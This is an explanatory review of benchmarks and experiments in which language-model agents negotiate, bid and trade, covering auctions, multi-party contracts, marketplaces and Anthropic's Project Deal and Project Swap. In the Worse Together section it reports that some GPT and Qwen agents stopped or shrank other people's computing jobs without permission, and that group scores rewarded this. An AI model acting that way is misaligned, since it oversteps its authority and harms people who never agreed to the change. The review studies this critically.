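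Full disclosure helped more when the trades were more complicated. With ten resources, it increased the realised gains of nine models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. With so many possible exchanges, knowing only the order of the other side's preferences was often not enough to find a good one.

### Why did the auctions lose trades?

In the double auction, every buyer submits one bid and every seller one asking price, without discussion. The program pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

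Erdogan and colleagues propose that disclosing each side's exact figures to the other leads both to demand more, until bids and asking prices no longer meet. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and a seller's cost is 60. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid 85 and the seller might ask 75, and they might trade at 80. If both know both figures, the seller may ask 90 because the buyer could afford it, and the buyer may bid 70 because the seller could accept it. They then make no trade and lose the whole surplus of 40.

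Pairing the wrong buyers and sellers explains almost none of the value the auctions lost. To check this, the researchers calculated the gains if every profitable pair had traded regardless of price. Those gains were above 99% of the maximum for every model under both coarse and full disclosure.

The agents evidently used the disclosed information to claim more for their own side. Under full disclosure, sellers asked for prices further above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine. The exception, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was also the only model whose total gains did not fall. In a smaller experiment with four models, giving exact figures only to sellers raised the sellers' share of the gains, and giving them only to buyers lowered it.

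The losses under full disclosure were greatest in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a large surplus. Nine models completed fewer trades in these markets, while several completed more where that trade had only a small surplus. Exact figures may help agents find a workable price when the surplus is small, but lead them to demand too much when it is large.

The agents may have chosen incompatible prices because they were greedy or because they failed to coordinate, and the data can't show which. When both sides know that the value is 100 and the cost is 60, any price between those figures is an equilibrium if both submit it, and the prompt does not suggest which one to choose. Two agents could each want a reasonable deal and still submit incompatible prices. Researchers could test this by suggesting the midpoint of the value and cost as a reference price. If agents then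 completed most of the trades they had been losing, poor coordination would be the better explanation.

The result changes when agents can reply to each other. In the single-item game with four messages, full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's deal rate from 70% to 93.3%, but the rescaled Nash product of the completed deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24, which means that one side took most of the surplus.

The size of the fall for Claude Opus 5.5 is uncertain because it comes from 30 selected markets, with low reasoning effort, and the study's confidence intervals do not include variation between repeated runs of the same market. The direction is better established because Erdogan and colleagues also tested all six pairings of four models, with each model taking the buyers' side and then the sellers'. Full disclosure reduced the total gains in every pairing, by between 4.9 and 14.6 points.

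### What should a paper publish?

To reproduce a test, other researchers need the exact scenarios and the random seed that generated them. The seed fixes the values and costs, but a commercial model may still answer the same prompt differently. Researchers should therefore repeat each scenario and publish every result, including invalid actions and failed negotiations.

Researchers should publish the full prompts for both roles, along with settings such as reasoning effort, temperature (which controls how random the model's replies are) and maximum reply length. They should also include version dates in model names where these exist. Erdogan and colleagues list one model with a date, as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, but another only as gpt-6-sol. If a company later updates the model behind an undated name, nobody can repeat the test exactly. Publishing the date of each run would at least show which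 results might be affected.

Full transcripts allow others to check the scoring. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* used GPT-4o mini to extract the terms of each deal, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repeat the extraction for 300 negotiations. The two models agreed every time on whether there was a deal. They disagreed about one payment because an agent had given a price per unit instead of a total. A search of the whole dataset found four such cases, which were corrected.

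A paper should also report each side's cost and token count (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write). These figures help others plan a replication and can show whether one agent did much more reasoning than its opponent.

Every average needs an uncertainty interval and a statement of what the interval covers. Recalculating the average many times with different random selections of scenarios shows how much the result depends on the choice of scenarios. Researchers also need repeated runs to show how much the result would change if the same agents negotiated again. The intervals should treat all runs of one scenario as a group, because 20 repetitions of one sale are not 20 independent sales.

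## What changes when more than two agents take part?

A second seller can change the price even without making a sale. In the running example, the buyer values an item at 100 and the seller's cost is 60. If another seller offers the same item at a cost of 70, the first seller can no longer expect much more than 70, because the buyer could buy from the second. The buyer's surplus is then at least about 30.

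With more than two parties, agents can also trade with the wrong partner. For example, two buyers might value an item at 100 and 65, while two sellers have costs of 60 and 90.

| Who trades | Deals | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 buyer with the 60 seller | 1 | 40 |
| The 100 buyer with the 90 seller, and the 65 buyer with the 60 seller | 2 | 10 + 5 = 15 |

The second row has twice as many deals, and everyone who trades gains, but the market as a whole gets less than half of the possible surplus. A test that scored each negotiation separately would record two successes and miss the lost surplus.

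Agents in a group can also form coalitions. If three agents divide 60 by majority vote, any two can take 30 each and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of them 35 to change sides, and the agent left out of the new pair can do the same. Whatever the division, two of the agents can always agree on another that gives them both more. But if one agent has a veto, no division can pass without its support, so the other two have to compete for it.

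Timing matters more too, because an agent with an acceptable offer has to decide whether to wait for a better one from another agent. A deal can also harm those who had no part in it.

When a group of agents does badly, the agents may be reasoning poorly, the rules may make a good result hard to reach, or each agent may have more text than it can keep track of. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to swap the model, alter a rule or shorten the text, making only one of these changes at a time.

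### Six parties and one contract

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLM-Deliberation, a benchmark in which six agents negotiate a single contract for a building project. One party proposes the project and will run it, and another funds it. The others may benefit from the project, want limits on it (as environmentalists do), or oppose it because it would disrupt their work or living conditions.

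The contract covers five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible contracts. Each party has a secret score for every option, and a whole contract can score at most 100 for any party. An environmental group might give 45 points to strict protection of the site, 20 to partial protection and none to the funding arrangements. Each party also has a secret minimum score. A contract passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the proposer and the funder, so either of those two can veto it.

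In the base game, about 55 of the 720 possible contracts (7.6%) pass. Designers can make the game harder by raising the minimums or changing the scores so that fewer contracts pass. They can also change the story. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model write three new games, then checked them for consistency and assigned the scores themselves.

The proposer opens with its ideal contract. The six agents then take 24 turns in total, in random order, and each sees only the last six messages. Finally, the proposer makes an official offer. In other versions, one agent is greedy or tries to sabotage the talks.

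If the ordinary game ends without a deal, each party gets its minimum score. A party outvoted by the other five gets less than it would have if there had been no deal. With the best instructions, GPT-4's final offer satisfied at least five parties in 81% of games but all six in only 33%, so in nearly half of the games a deal passed that left one party below its minimum.

GPT-4's success rate depended heavily on those instructions. It was 15% when the prompt included every suggested reasoning step, and 81% when it left out two of them, scoring earlier proposals and drafting several candidate contracts. GPT-3.5 never exceeded 20%. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, published at NeurIPS 2024, still reports in its final abstract that GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B underperformed in the harder and less cooperative games. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly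 of historical interest.

The game's design has outlasted its results, but the *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* questions what the game measures. Only the proposer can make the final offer, and a program casts the other votes based on the secret scores, so the other agents can affect the outcome only by persuading the proposer. The study therefore had the proposer choose a contract alone, with its own scores and the public description of the game but no messages. In many versions, the proposer did about as well alone as a full group of six.

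The proposer can infer much of what each party wants from names such as "Environmental League" and "Department of Tourism". A model may therefore score well by guessing the preferences of a typical environmental group, with little negotiation. Designers could test this by including some parties whose preferences do not fit their names, such as an environmental group that mostly cares about local jobs. The proposer would then have to learn those preferences from the conversation.

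### A trading game without a fixed agenda

In LLM-Deliberation, the issues and options are fixed in advance. Feng, Chen and He (2026), in *SidConArena*, published in June, let agents decide what to trade and with whom. Their environment adapts the board game Sidereal Confluence, and each turn has three phases:

- *Trade.* Agents send messages and make binding offers to exchange resources.
- *Production.* Each agent runs converters that turn some resources into others, such as three units of energy into one of "hypertech".
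- *Auction.* Agents submit sealed bids for colonies and technologies that increase future production. They pay in a resource called Ships.

No agent starts with enough of the right resources to run all of its converters, so all of them can gain from trade. An agent's score is the value of what it holds at the end. When every player used the same model, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview were among the best performers, while GPT-4o mini scored much lower.

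Feng and colleagues report that agents misprice goods relative to the game's own table of values, which lists a Ship at about 1. GPT-4o mini traded three units of Industry, worth 3, for one Ship and described this as a good deal. Claude Opus 4 advertised a trade of two units of Food, worth 2, for one Ship and described the price as fair.

The evidence for a general bias is thin. Feng and colleagues selected four examples from the recorded games and did not estimate how often such errors occur. In one, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave up a Ship for two units of Culture worth 2 and called it a good deal, which it was by the listed values. In another, Qwen-Plus asked for goods worth 5.5 in return for a Ship, which could have been an ambitious opening price. A Ship can also be worth more than its listed value just before an auction, because an agent may use it to win an asset that produces goods for the rest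 of the game.

The software checks and carries out every trade, and the agents had little trouble following the rules, so trouble with the rules probably didn't cause the two clear overpayments. Researchers could give agents a calculator that adds up the listed value of each side of a trade. If agents still overpaid for Ships, poor arithmetic would not explain it.

### Finding a seller among 300 businesses

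Agents in these two games know from the start who the other players are, but a customer in a real market first has to find someone to buy from. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents an environment that includes this step. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a crispy flautas plate and has outdoor seating and live music. Each business has its own agent, which knows the business's menu, prices and amenities.

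The agents connect to a central server through three endpoints, which are addresses that accept requests from a program:

- *Register* adds an agent to the market, with a description of its services.
- *Protocol* returns a list of the actions currently available.
- *Action* carries out one of them.

The five actions available to agents are searching, sending a text message, sending an order proposal, paying, and receiving messages. An order proposal is a structured offer that lists items, quantities and prices. Only customers' agents search and pay, while businesses' agents reply to them and make proposals. Because agents can request the current list of actions, a designer could add refunds or reviews without rewriting the existing agents.

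A customer's gain from a purchase is:

- utility = *V* × *F* − *P*

*V* is the value of having the whole request met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. *P* is the price paid.

If a flautas plate costs $11 on average, *V* is $22. A customer who pays $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music gains $12. One who pays $9 at a restaurant without live music loses $9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all customers. It leaves out the businesses' profits, so a lower price always raises it.

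Bansal and colleagues tested restaurants and building contractors, in markets with either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. They compared the agents with four simple rules, each of which considers only businesses that sell the right items:

| Rule | What it takes into account |
|---|---|
| Choose at random | Items only |
| Choose the cheapest | Items and prices |
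| Choose at random among businesses with the right amenities | Items and amenities |
| Choose the cheapest with the right amenities (the optimum) | Items, prices and amenities |

These baselines help show where welfare is lost. For example, if agents do no better than the second rule, they are probably failing to check amenities. The researchers also varied the search tool. In the realistic version, an agent wrote its own queries and got pages of ten results based on the words in the menus. In the perfect version, it got the three best matches for its request.

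With perfect search, where all the options were good, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum. With ordinary search, the leading proprietary models still beat the two rules that ignore amenities, but they fell further short of the optimum. Most of the welfare lost by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore came from difficulty finding suitable businesses and coping with unsuitable ones. Qwen3-14B did badly even with perfect search, because it sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought from several businesses without comparing them.

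### More search results, worse purchases

The agents in Magentic Marketplace did worse with more search results, even though a perfectly rational agent could ignore the extra ones and be no worse off. When the number of results rose from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was run at its minimal reasoning setting, so its figure may not apply at higher settings.

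Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results, so making agents contact more businesses would not be enough to get better results.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that two effects combine. An agent that contacts more businesses has more text to keep track of, and it is also more likely to get an early offer from an unsuitable one. Such an offer would do little harm if agents waited and compared. Researchers could test the two explanations by having the marketplace hold back offers until every business an agent contacted had replied. If welfare recovered, hasty acceptance would be the main cause. Otherwise, the volume of text would be a more likely explanation, which researchers could check by condensing the replies into a short table.

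### The first offer usually wins

Every model in the study strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. Agents chose it in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely chose the third offer. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some conditions.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, every model strongly favored fast responders, choosing the first offer at least 4.5 times as often as the third. The ratio was lowest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. If an agent never chose the third offer, the ratio has no finite value. The abstract gives the advantage as 10 to 30 times for all models, but "at least 4.5 times" would be more accurate.

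Order mattered much less in the search results. Frontier models chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of its position in the list. A small model, Qwen3-4B, was the exception, choosing the third business in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches. Stronger models can evidently weigh several options shown together, but they seem to stop looking when options arrive one at a time. A marketplace could reduce that problem by delivering offers in batches.

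An agent that accepts the first of three equally good offers saves time and loses nothing. A bias toward first offers harms customers when a better offer is on its way. To measure the harm, researchers would need to vary how much better the later offers are and how long they take to arrive. Even a harmless bias could shape a market, though, because businesses would have more reason to answer quickly than to cut prices or improve their service.

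The newest model in these experiments was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Feng and colleagues later reported some evidence of similar behaviour in SidConArena. An agent held a scarce hypertech token that several players wanted, but it accepted the first reasonable offer without making a counter-offer or asking anyone else to beat the price. This is one selected example rather than a measured rate, and neither study covers the models released in late 2026.

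### What AgenticPay's lower market scores mean

In the latest AgenticPay results, from November 2026, Liu and colleagues found that the average GlobalScore fell from 36.4 in two-party tasks to 30.7 in markets with several buyers or sellers. The size of the drop depended on the model.

| Model | Fall in score | Two-party tasks | Larger markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-38B | 11.5 | 31.5 | 20.0 |
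| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 7.7 | 30.9 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.7 | 47.3 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 36.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.7 | 35.3 | 34.6 |

Part of the fall may come from the scoring rule. GlobalScore measures each side's gain as a share of the maximum joint surplus, and in a larger market that maximum comes from the best possible pair of buyer and seller. Suppose the best pair could create a surplus of 55, but the buyer deals with a seller when the two can create at most 40. If they create all 40 and split it equally in the first round, the deal scores 62.3. The same deal would score 100 in a two-party task. The score is lower because of the choice of partner, not because the two agents bargained badly. Competition among sellers can lower the score further, because it tends to make the split less equal.

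An experiment with Qwen3-VL suggests that the agents' own limitations also matter. In the standard setup, each agent privately estimates its counterpart's limit and plans a strategy before writing a message. Removing this step lowered the score by 3.5 points in two-party tasks and 5.7 points in larger markets. Keeping track of the other side seems to help more when there are several counterparts, at least for this model.

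### Twenty retailers competing for stock

An agent in AgenticPay can lose surplus by choosing the wrong partner, while one in Zheng, Duan and colleagues' *Market-Bench* (2026) can fail to get into the market at all. Twenty models run competing shops for six periods without talking to each other. They start with equal funds and bid for limited stock in a sealed auction where winners pay what they bid. Each shop then sets its prices and writes a slogan. A program makes customers more likely to notice a shop whose slogan matches their hidden tastes, and they buy from the cheapest shop they have noticed that has the item.

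Each shop started with 22,500. Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 26,104, but 14 of the 20 models averaged less than 3,500. Profit correlated strongly with how much customer demand a shop could meet (rank correlation 0.88) and only weakly with how well its slogan matched customers' tastes (0.16).

Marketing skill may still matter in such markets. The models' slogans matched customers' tastes about equally well, with average scores between 0.64 and 0.69, so differences in slogans could explain little of the difference in profits. A customer could also notice as many as 20 shops, the total number in the market, so the most patient customers may have noticed most shops whatever their slogans.

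The rules also magnify small differences, so profit can exaggerate gaps in skill. A shop that wins stock in the first period has more money to bid with in the second, while a shop that wins none has nothing to sell. Qwen3 30B-A3B earned zero in every run because it never produced a valid bid, so its profit doesn't show whether it could run a shop.

Even a leading model could make such a mistake. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro has 22,500 to spend and bids for 110 units at 51, another 110 at 51, and 75 at 151. The bids total 22,545, and the rules reject any set of bids that exceeds a shop's funds. Each period had two rounds of bidding, so an agent had a chance to correct such an error. A benchmark could report rejected bids separately from profit, so that readers could distinguish poor business decisions from arithmetic or formatting errors.

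### One agent each, or one agent for everyone?

People who share a budget or a calendar could each send their own agent, or they could all use the same one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements using models from 2026. In one condition, a single agent, called the coordinator, served everyone. In another, each person had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. Three of the paper's four environments form a benchmark called MAMUBench. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5.

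| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the maximum | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | Value merged, as a share of the best plan | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the remaining environment, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did.

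The coordinator has the advantage of seeing everyone's requests at once. It also has more text to read, so the amount of information cannot explain why teams did worse. Paliskara and colleagues looked for other causes by changing the teams' instructions, responsibilities and software, and found that the causes differed from task to task.

*Teams sharing a computing budget needed someone to set priorities.* Teams of 4 to 16 agents, acting as researchers, had more work than the budget allowed. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own to direct the others improved results for teams of every size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. The agents could evidently do the work but had not agreed on whose jobs should come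 first.

Some agents dealt with the shortage by stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without permission. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode on average, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than episodes without it in the same scenario, so a group score can reward an agent for overriding people it does not represent.

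The clinic's agents needed clearer instructions. The calendar was full, so an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone with a routine appointment. That person had not asked for anything and could easily lose out, so the scoring counts a success only if the displaced patient gets a new appointment.

Agents often put urgent patients on a waiting list, sent them elsewhere or booked them for a later day. The researchers told them to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% for a coordinator without them. Opus 5 teams did better when they could not message each other (81.0% against 69.5% in comparable episodes), though they could still share information through patients' notes.

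*Group bookings went better when the agent had to read its messages before checkout.* Across four models, the request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of episodes. But the software delivered messages between the agent's turns, and the agent had seen the request before ordering in only 47% to 67% of episodes. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. Claude Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73.1% of them, compared with 45.5% in reruns without the block. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. Allowing only a lead agent to check out made almost no difference, although a lead had helped a lot with the computing budget.

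Rerunning failed episodes unchanged is an important control because more than half of the 73.1% came from giving the agents a second try. Without this control, the whole 73.1% would have looked like the effect of the new rule.

### A town where money stops moving

Outcomes for a whole economy can take much longer to appear. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulation of a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked, shopped and ran some of the 762 businesses, and the simulation software recorded every rupee. The researchers ran the simulation 91 times, usually for two simulated weeks.

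Tourists arrived 12 times as often in some runs as in others. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high in the busy runs, but wages were only 1.03 times as high, and that wage difference could easily be due to chance. Owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices in both busy and quiet runs. Because these figures compare separate runs, they do not show how a single town changes during a boom.

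In another experiment, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees. Almost two weeks later, they still held 96.7% of it. They had spent 3% to 4%, compared with the 20% to 50% that Regmi and colleagues cite for human households.

The town's design partly explains why the agents seemed to be poor shopkeepers and reluctant shoppers. Regmi and colleagues say that the design made menu prices sticky and that they have not separated this effect from the agents' choices. Agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions per run. A simple test would be to remind owners that they can raise wages or prices when business is good. The researchers suggest a reminder about wages but did not try it.

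In the clearest failure caused by a rule, between 94% and 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could join. The agents were also partly at fault, because they kept sending invitations despite receiving the same plain error message thousands of times. But the limit made most of those conversations impossible, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether talking would have helped the agents trade.

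Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b lowered median wealth by 22.9% and more than doubled the failure rate of economic actions. Removing the agents' tools for storing and searching memories had no detectable effect on wealth or inequality, but the researchers had only six matched pairs of runs and could have missed a modest effect.

The length of a run also affected the conclusions. The correlation between the first and last rankings of agents by wealth was 0.964 after two weeks, 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26, though the last figure comes from a single run. A researcher who stopped after two weeks could have concluded that the ranking was fixed when it was changing slowly.

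## Does the person with the stronger model get the better deal?

Most of these tests use invented customers with invented preferences. Anthropic has run two experiments in which agents traded real goods on behalf of real people. In Project Deal, run in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings. In Project Swap, published in September 2026, they exchanged employees' books. In both, stronger models got better results for the people they represented. The experiments also showed that an agent can bargain well for something its principal doesn't want, a loss that doesn't show up when the preferences are invented.

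### Four markets with the same goods

For Project Deal, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings and haggled in ordinary language on Slack. Nobody could advise or overrule an agent once trading began.

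The same people and goods went through four markets. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead, and nobody knew this. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people met to hand over the goods.

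Nobody carried out the deals from the other three markets, so no employee lost money by having Haiku as an agent. But employees didn't know which market was real when they rated the results, so they had a reason to take all four seriously.

### Separating the model from the person and the item

Some people had more attractive things to sell than others. Suppose Ana makes 8 deals with Opus and 6 with Haiku, while Ben, who has little that anyone wants, makes 3 with Opus and 1 with Haiku. Opus adds two deals for each of them, but comparing only Ana's deals with Opus to Ben's with Haiku would show a difference of seven.

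Person fixed effects avoid this mistake by giving each person a separate baseline in the regression, so the estimate comes from people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Which market they had Opus in was random. They made an average of 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku (*p* = 0.001; a difference this large would be very unlikely if the model had no effect). That is a large gain, since the average person took part in about 5.4 deals in the real market.

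Prices need a similar correction for the item sold, because a snowboard costs more than a bag of ping-pong balls. Many items sold in more than one market, so researchers can compare prices for the same item. For example, an Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it for $35. Across the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item.

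Anthropic also fitted a regression to all 782 deals:

- price = item's usual price + effect of the market + *a* × (Opus seller) + *b* × (Opus buyer) + error

The bracketed terms are 1 if that side's agent ran on Opus and 0 if it ran on Haiku. The estimates, both statistically significant, were *a* = +$2.68 and *b* = −$2.45, so Opus earned more than Haiku as a seller and paid less as a buyer. The all-Opus markets don't compare the two models, but they help establish each item's usual price.

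These amounts are large in a market where the median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05. Someone who made 5.4 deals, half as buyer and half as seller, would be about $14 worse off with Haiku from prices alone.

Simple averages overstate the effect of the buyer's model. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. In the regression, the buyer's model accounts for only $2.45, and much of the rest probably reflects differences in what was for sale.

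The regression includes only completed deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that it might overstate the effect if Opus agents found better opportunities. A few expensive items may also strongly influence the average. If the ruby was one of the 44 items in the paired comparison, its $30 gap accounts for almost a fifth of the total difference. The evidence that Opus made an item more likely to sell is weaker than the evidence on prices. The estimated increase was 6.6 percentage points (*p* = 0.057).

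### Who pays for the advantage?

The two price effects almost cancel out when both sides have the better model. The table shows the price the regression predicts for an item, compared with the price in a sale between two Haiku agents.

| | Haiku buyer | Opus buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku seller | $0 | −$2.45 |
| Opus seller | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

A seller who upgrades alone gains $2.68, all of it from the buyer. If the buyer then upgrades too, the price returns almost to where it began and both now pay for a more expensive model, even though each had a good reason to upgrade. The table's figures depend on the two effects adding together, which they may not do if Opus does especially well against a weak opponent.

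The extra deals are harder to interpret. Some may be worthwhile trades that Haiku would have missed, which would make the whole market better off. Others may be trades that an Opus agent won from a Haiku agent selling something similar. The 2.07 figure comes from comparing people within mixed markets, so it can't show how many more deals there would be if everyone had Opus. The real all-Opus market had 186 deals, slightly fewer than the average of 195.5 across all four markets, so there is no sign that replacing Haiku increases the total.

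### Did anyone notice?

Anthropic reports that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents.

These nearly identical averages could be misleading. If the two ends of the scale stand for the seller and the buyer, an Opus agent that sells at a high price and one that buys at a low price would move the rating in opposite directions. The average would stay near 4 even if people recognised both deals as lopsided. Separate averages for buyers and sellers would show whether this happened.

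Participants also ranked their four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. If people had no preference for either, each ranking would be like tossing a coin:

- chance of 17 or more out of 28 = 17.2%
- chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction = 34.5%

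Chance could therefore easily explain the result. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The survey of 28 people is also weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer Opus runs from about 42% to 76%. Even if 70% of people preferred their Opus result, a survey of this size would have only about an even chance of detecting that preference. The satisfaction ratings are similarly uncertain. People rated Opus deals 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the reported *p*-value of 0.378 implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to +0.7.

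Survey participants could see the results of all four markets together, whereas a customer in an ordinary market sees one price and cannot know what a better agent would have paid. People who found it hard to spot a difference with the results side by side would probably find it even harder without that comparison.

### Asking for a tougher agent

Some participants told their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others asked for hard bargaining and low opening bids. Sellers who asked for aggression got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggression paid $0.56 more, which was not significant either.

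Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, but Project Deal can't establish this. The *p*-value for aggressive buyers implies that they could have paid anything from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, a range that includes the estimated $2.45 saving from having Opus. People also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways. The adjusted figure shows only whether telling the agent to be aggressive helps at a given asking price, so it leaves out any benefit of asking for more, which is one of a hard bargainer's main tactics. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

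The sample limits the other conclusions too. All 69 participants were volunteers from one AI company, all the agents were Claude models, and the goods were cheap. Colleagues who would soon meet to exchange a snowboard also had a reason to deal kindly that a landlord or an insurer might not have.

### A book for everyone

Project Deal had no independent record of what people wanted, so Anthropic could compare prices but not how well each agent understood its principal. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) added one. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and swapped the books on an open trading floor. The participants also ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could check the agents against those rankings.

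Afterwards, Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The participants, their books and their own rankings stayed the same, so the replays isolate the effect of a model or instruction much better than two mixed markets. But the replays don't add new participants, and another group might have different tastes or give less useful interviews.

*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), an article in the Swedish business publication Realtid, reports that there were 201 participants. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to look after everyone else's reading as well. The article reports that ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and that upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus raised its score by six times as much, or about 0.12.

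This is better evidence than Project Deal's that the model matters more than the instructions, because the experimenters set both. But it applies only to this pair of instructions, and a more specific strategy might matter more. The results also seem to conflict with Colliander's report that warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones in Vaccaro's competition at MIT. Both findings could be right, since an agent can write friendly messages while optimizing only for its own principal's book.

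A gain of 0.12 could come from finding a better match or from leaving someone else with a worse book. Comparing total scores across all-Haiku, mixed and all-Opus trading floors would distinguish the two. If the total rises when every agent uses Opus, the model creates value as well as redistributing it.

### What an agent learns in five minutes

The agents' rankings of the books agreed with people's own on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent would get about 27 right and 18 wrong, compared with 22 or 23 right from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make it easier to find out what people want.

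If people's true ratings of books and their agents' estimates of those ratings follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, agreement on 61% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. Even if an agent traded flawlessly and always obtained the book it ranked first, its principal would get only about 34% of the improvement over a random book that perfect knowledge would bring.

Real agents could do better or worse than this. If they know a person's strongest likes and dislikes more accurately than the order of the books in between, the loss would be smaller.

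Two further measurements would put the 61% in context. The first is how many pairs an agent would get right if it had never met its principal, since it could still guess that a popular novel would please most people. The second is how consistently people rank the same books. If the same employees ranked them again a week later and matched only 80% of their original choices, 80% would be a fairer ceiling than 100%.

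### Poor knowledge and poor trading

Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what agents didn't know about their participants, and less of it to how they traded. A researcher who has people's own rankings can separate these losses by comparing three results, all scored by those rankings:

- *W*<sub>1</sub>, the best possible exchange of books, based on people's own rankings
- *W*<sub>2</sub>, the exchange that would look best if the agents' estimates were correct
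- *W*<sub>3</sub>, the exchange that the agents actually reached

The loss from poor knowledge is *W*<sub>1</sub> − *W*<sub>2</sub>, and the loss from poor trading is *W*<sub>2</sub> − *W*<sub>3</sub>. If the average scores were 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55, the loss from poor knowledge would be 0.20 and the loss from poor trading 0.05. An agent that negotiated better but knew no more about people's tastes could recover at most 0.05. The trading loss can be negative, because an agent that is mistaken about what its principal wants may fail to get what it seeks and end up with something the principal prefers.

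Most benchmarks can measure only the trading loss, because they give each agent its principal's exact values. In the running example, the buyer values the item at 100 and fast delivery at another 20, and the seller's costs are 60 for the item and 5 for fast delivery. The table shows what happens when the buyer's agent has the wrong figures.

| What the buyer's agent believes | Deal | Gain by the agent's figures | Buyer's real gain |
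|---|---|---|---|
| The correct values | 90, fast delivery | 30 | 30 |
| Fast delivery is worth nothing to the buyer | 80, standard delivery | 20 | 20 |
| The item is worth 120 | 105, standard delivery | 15 | −5 |

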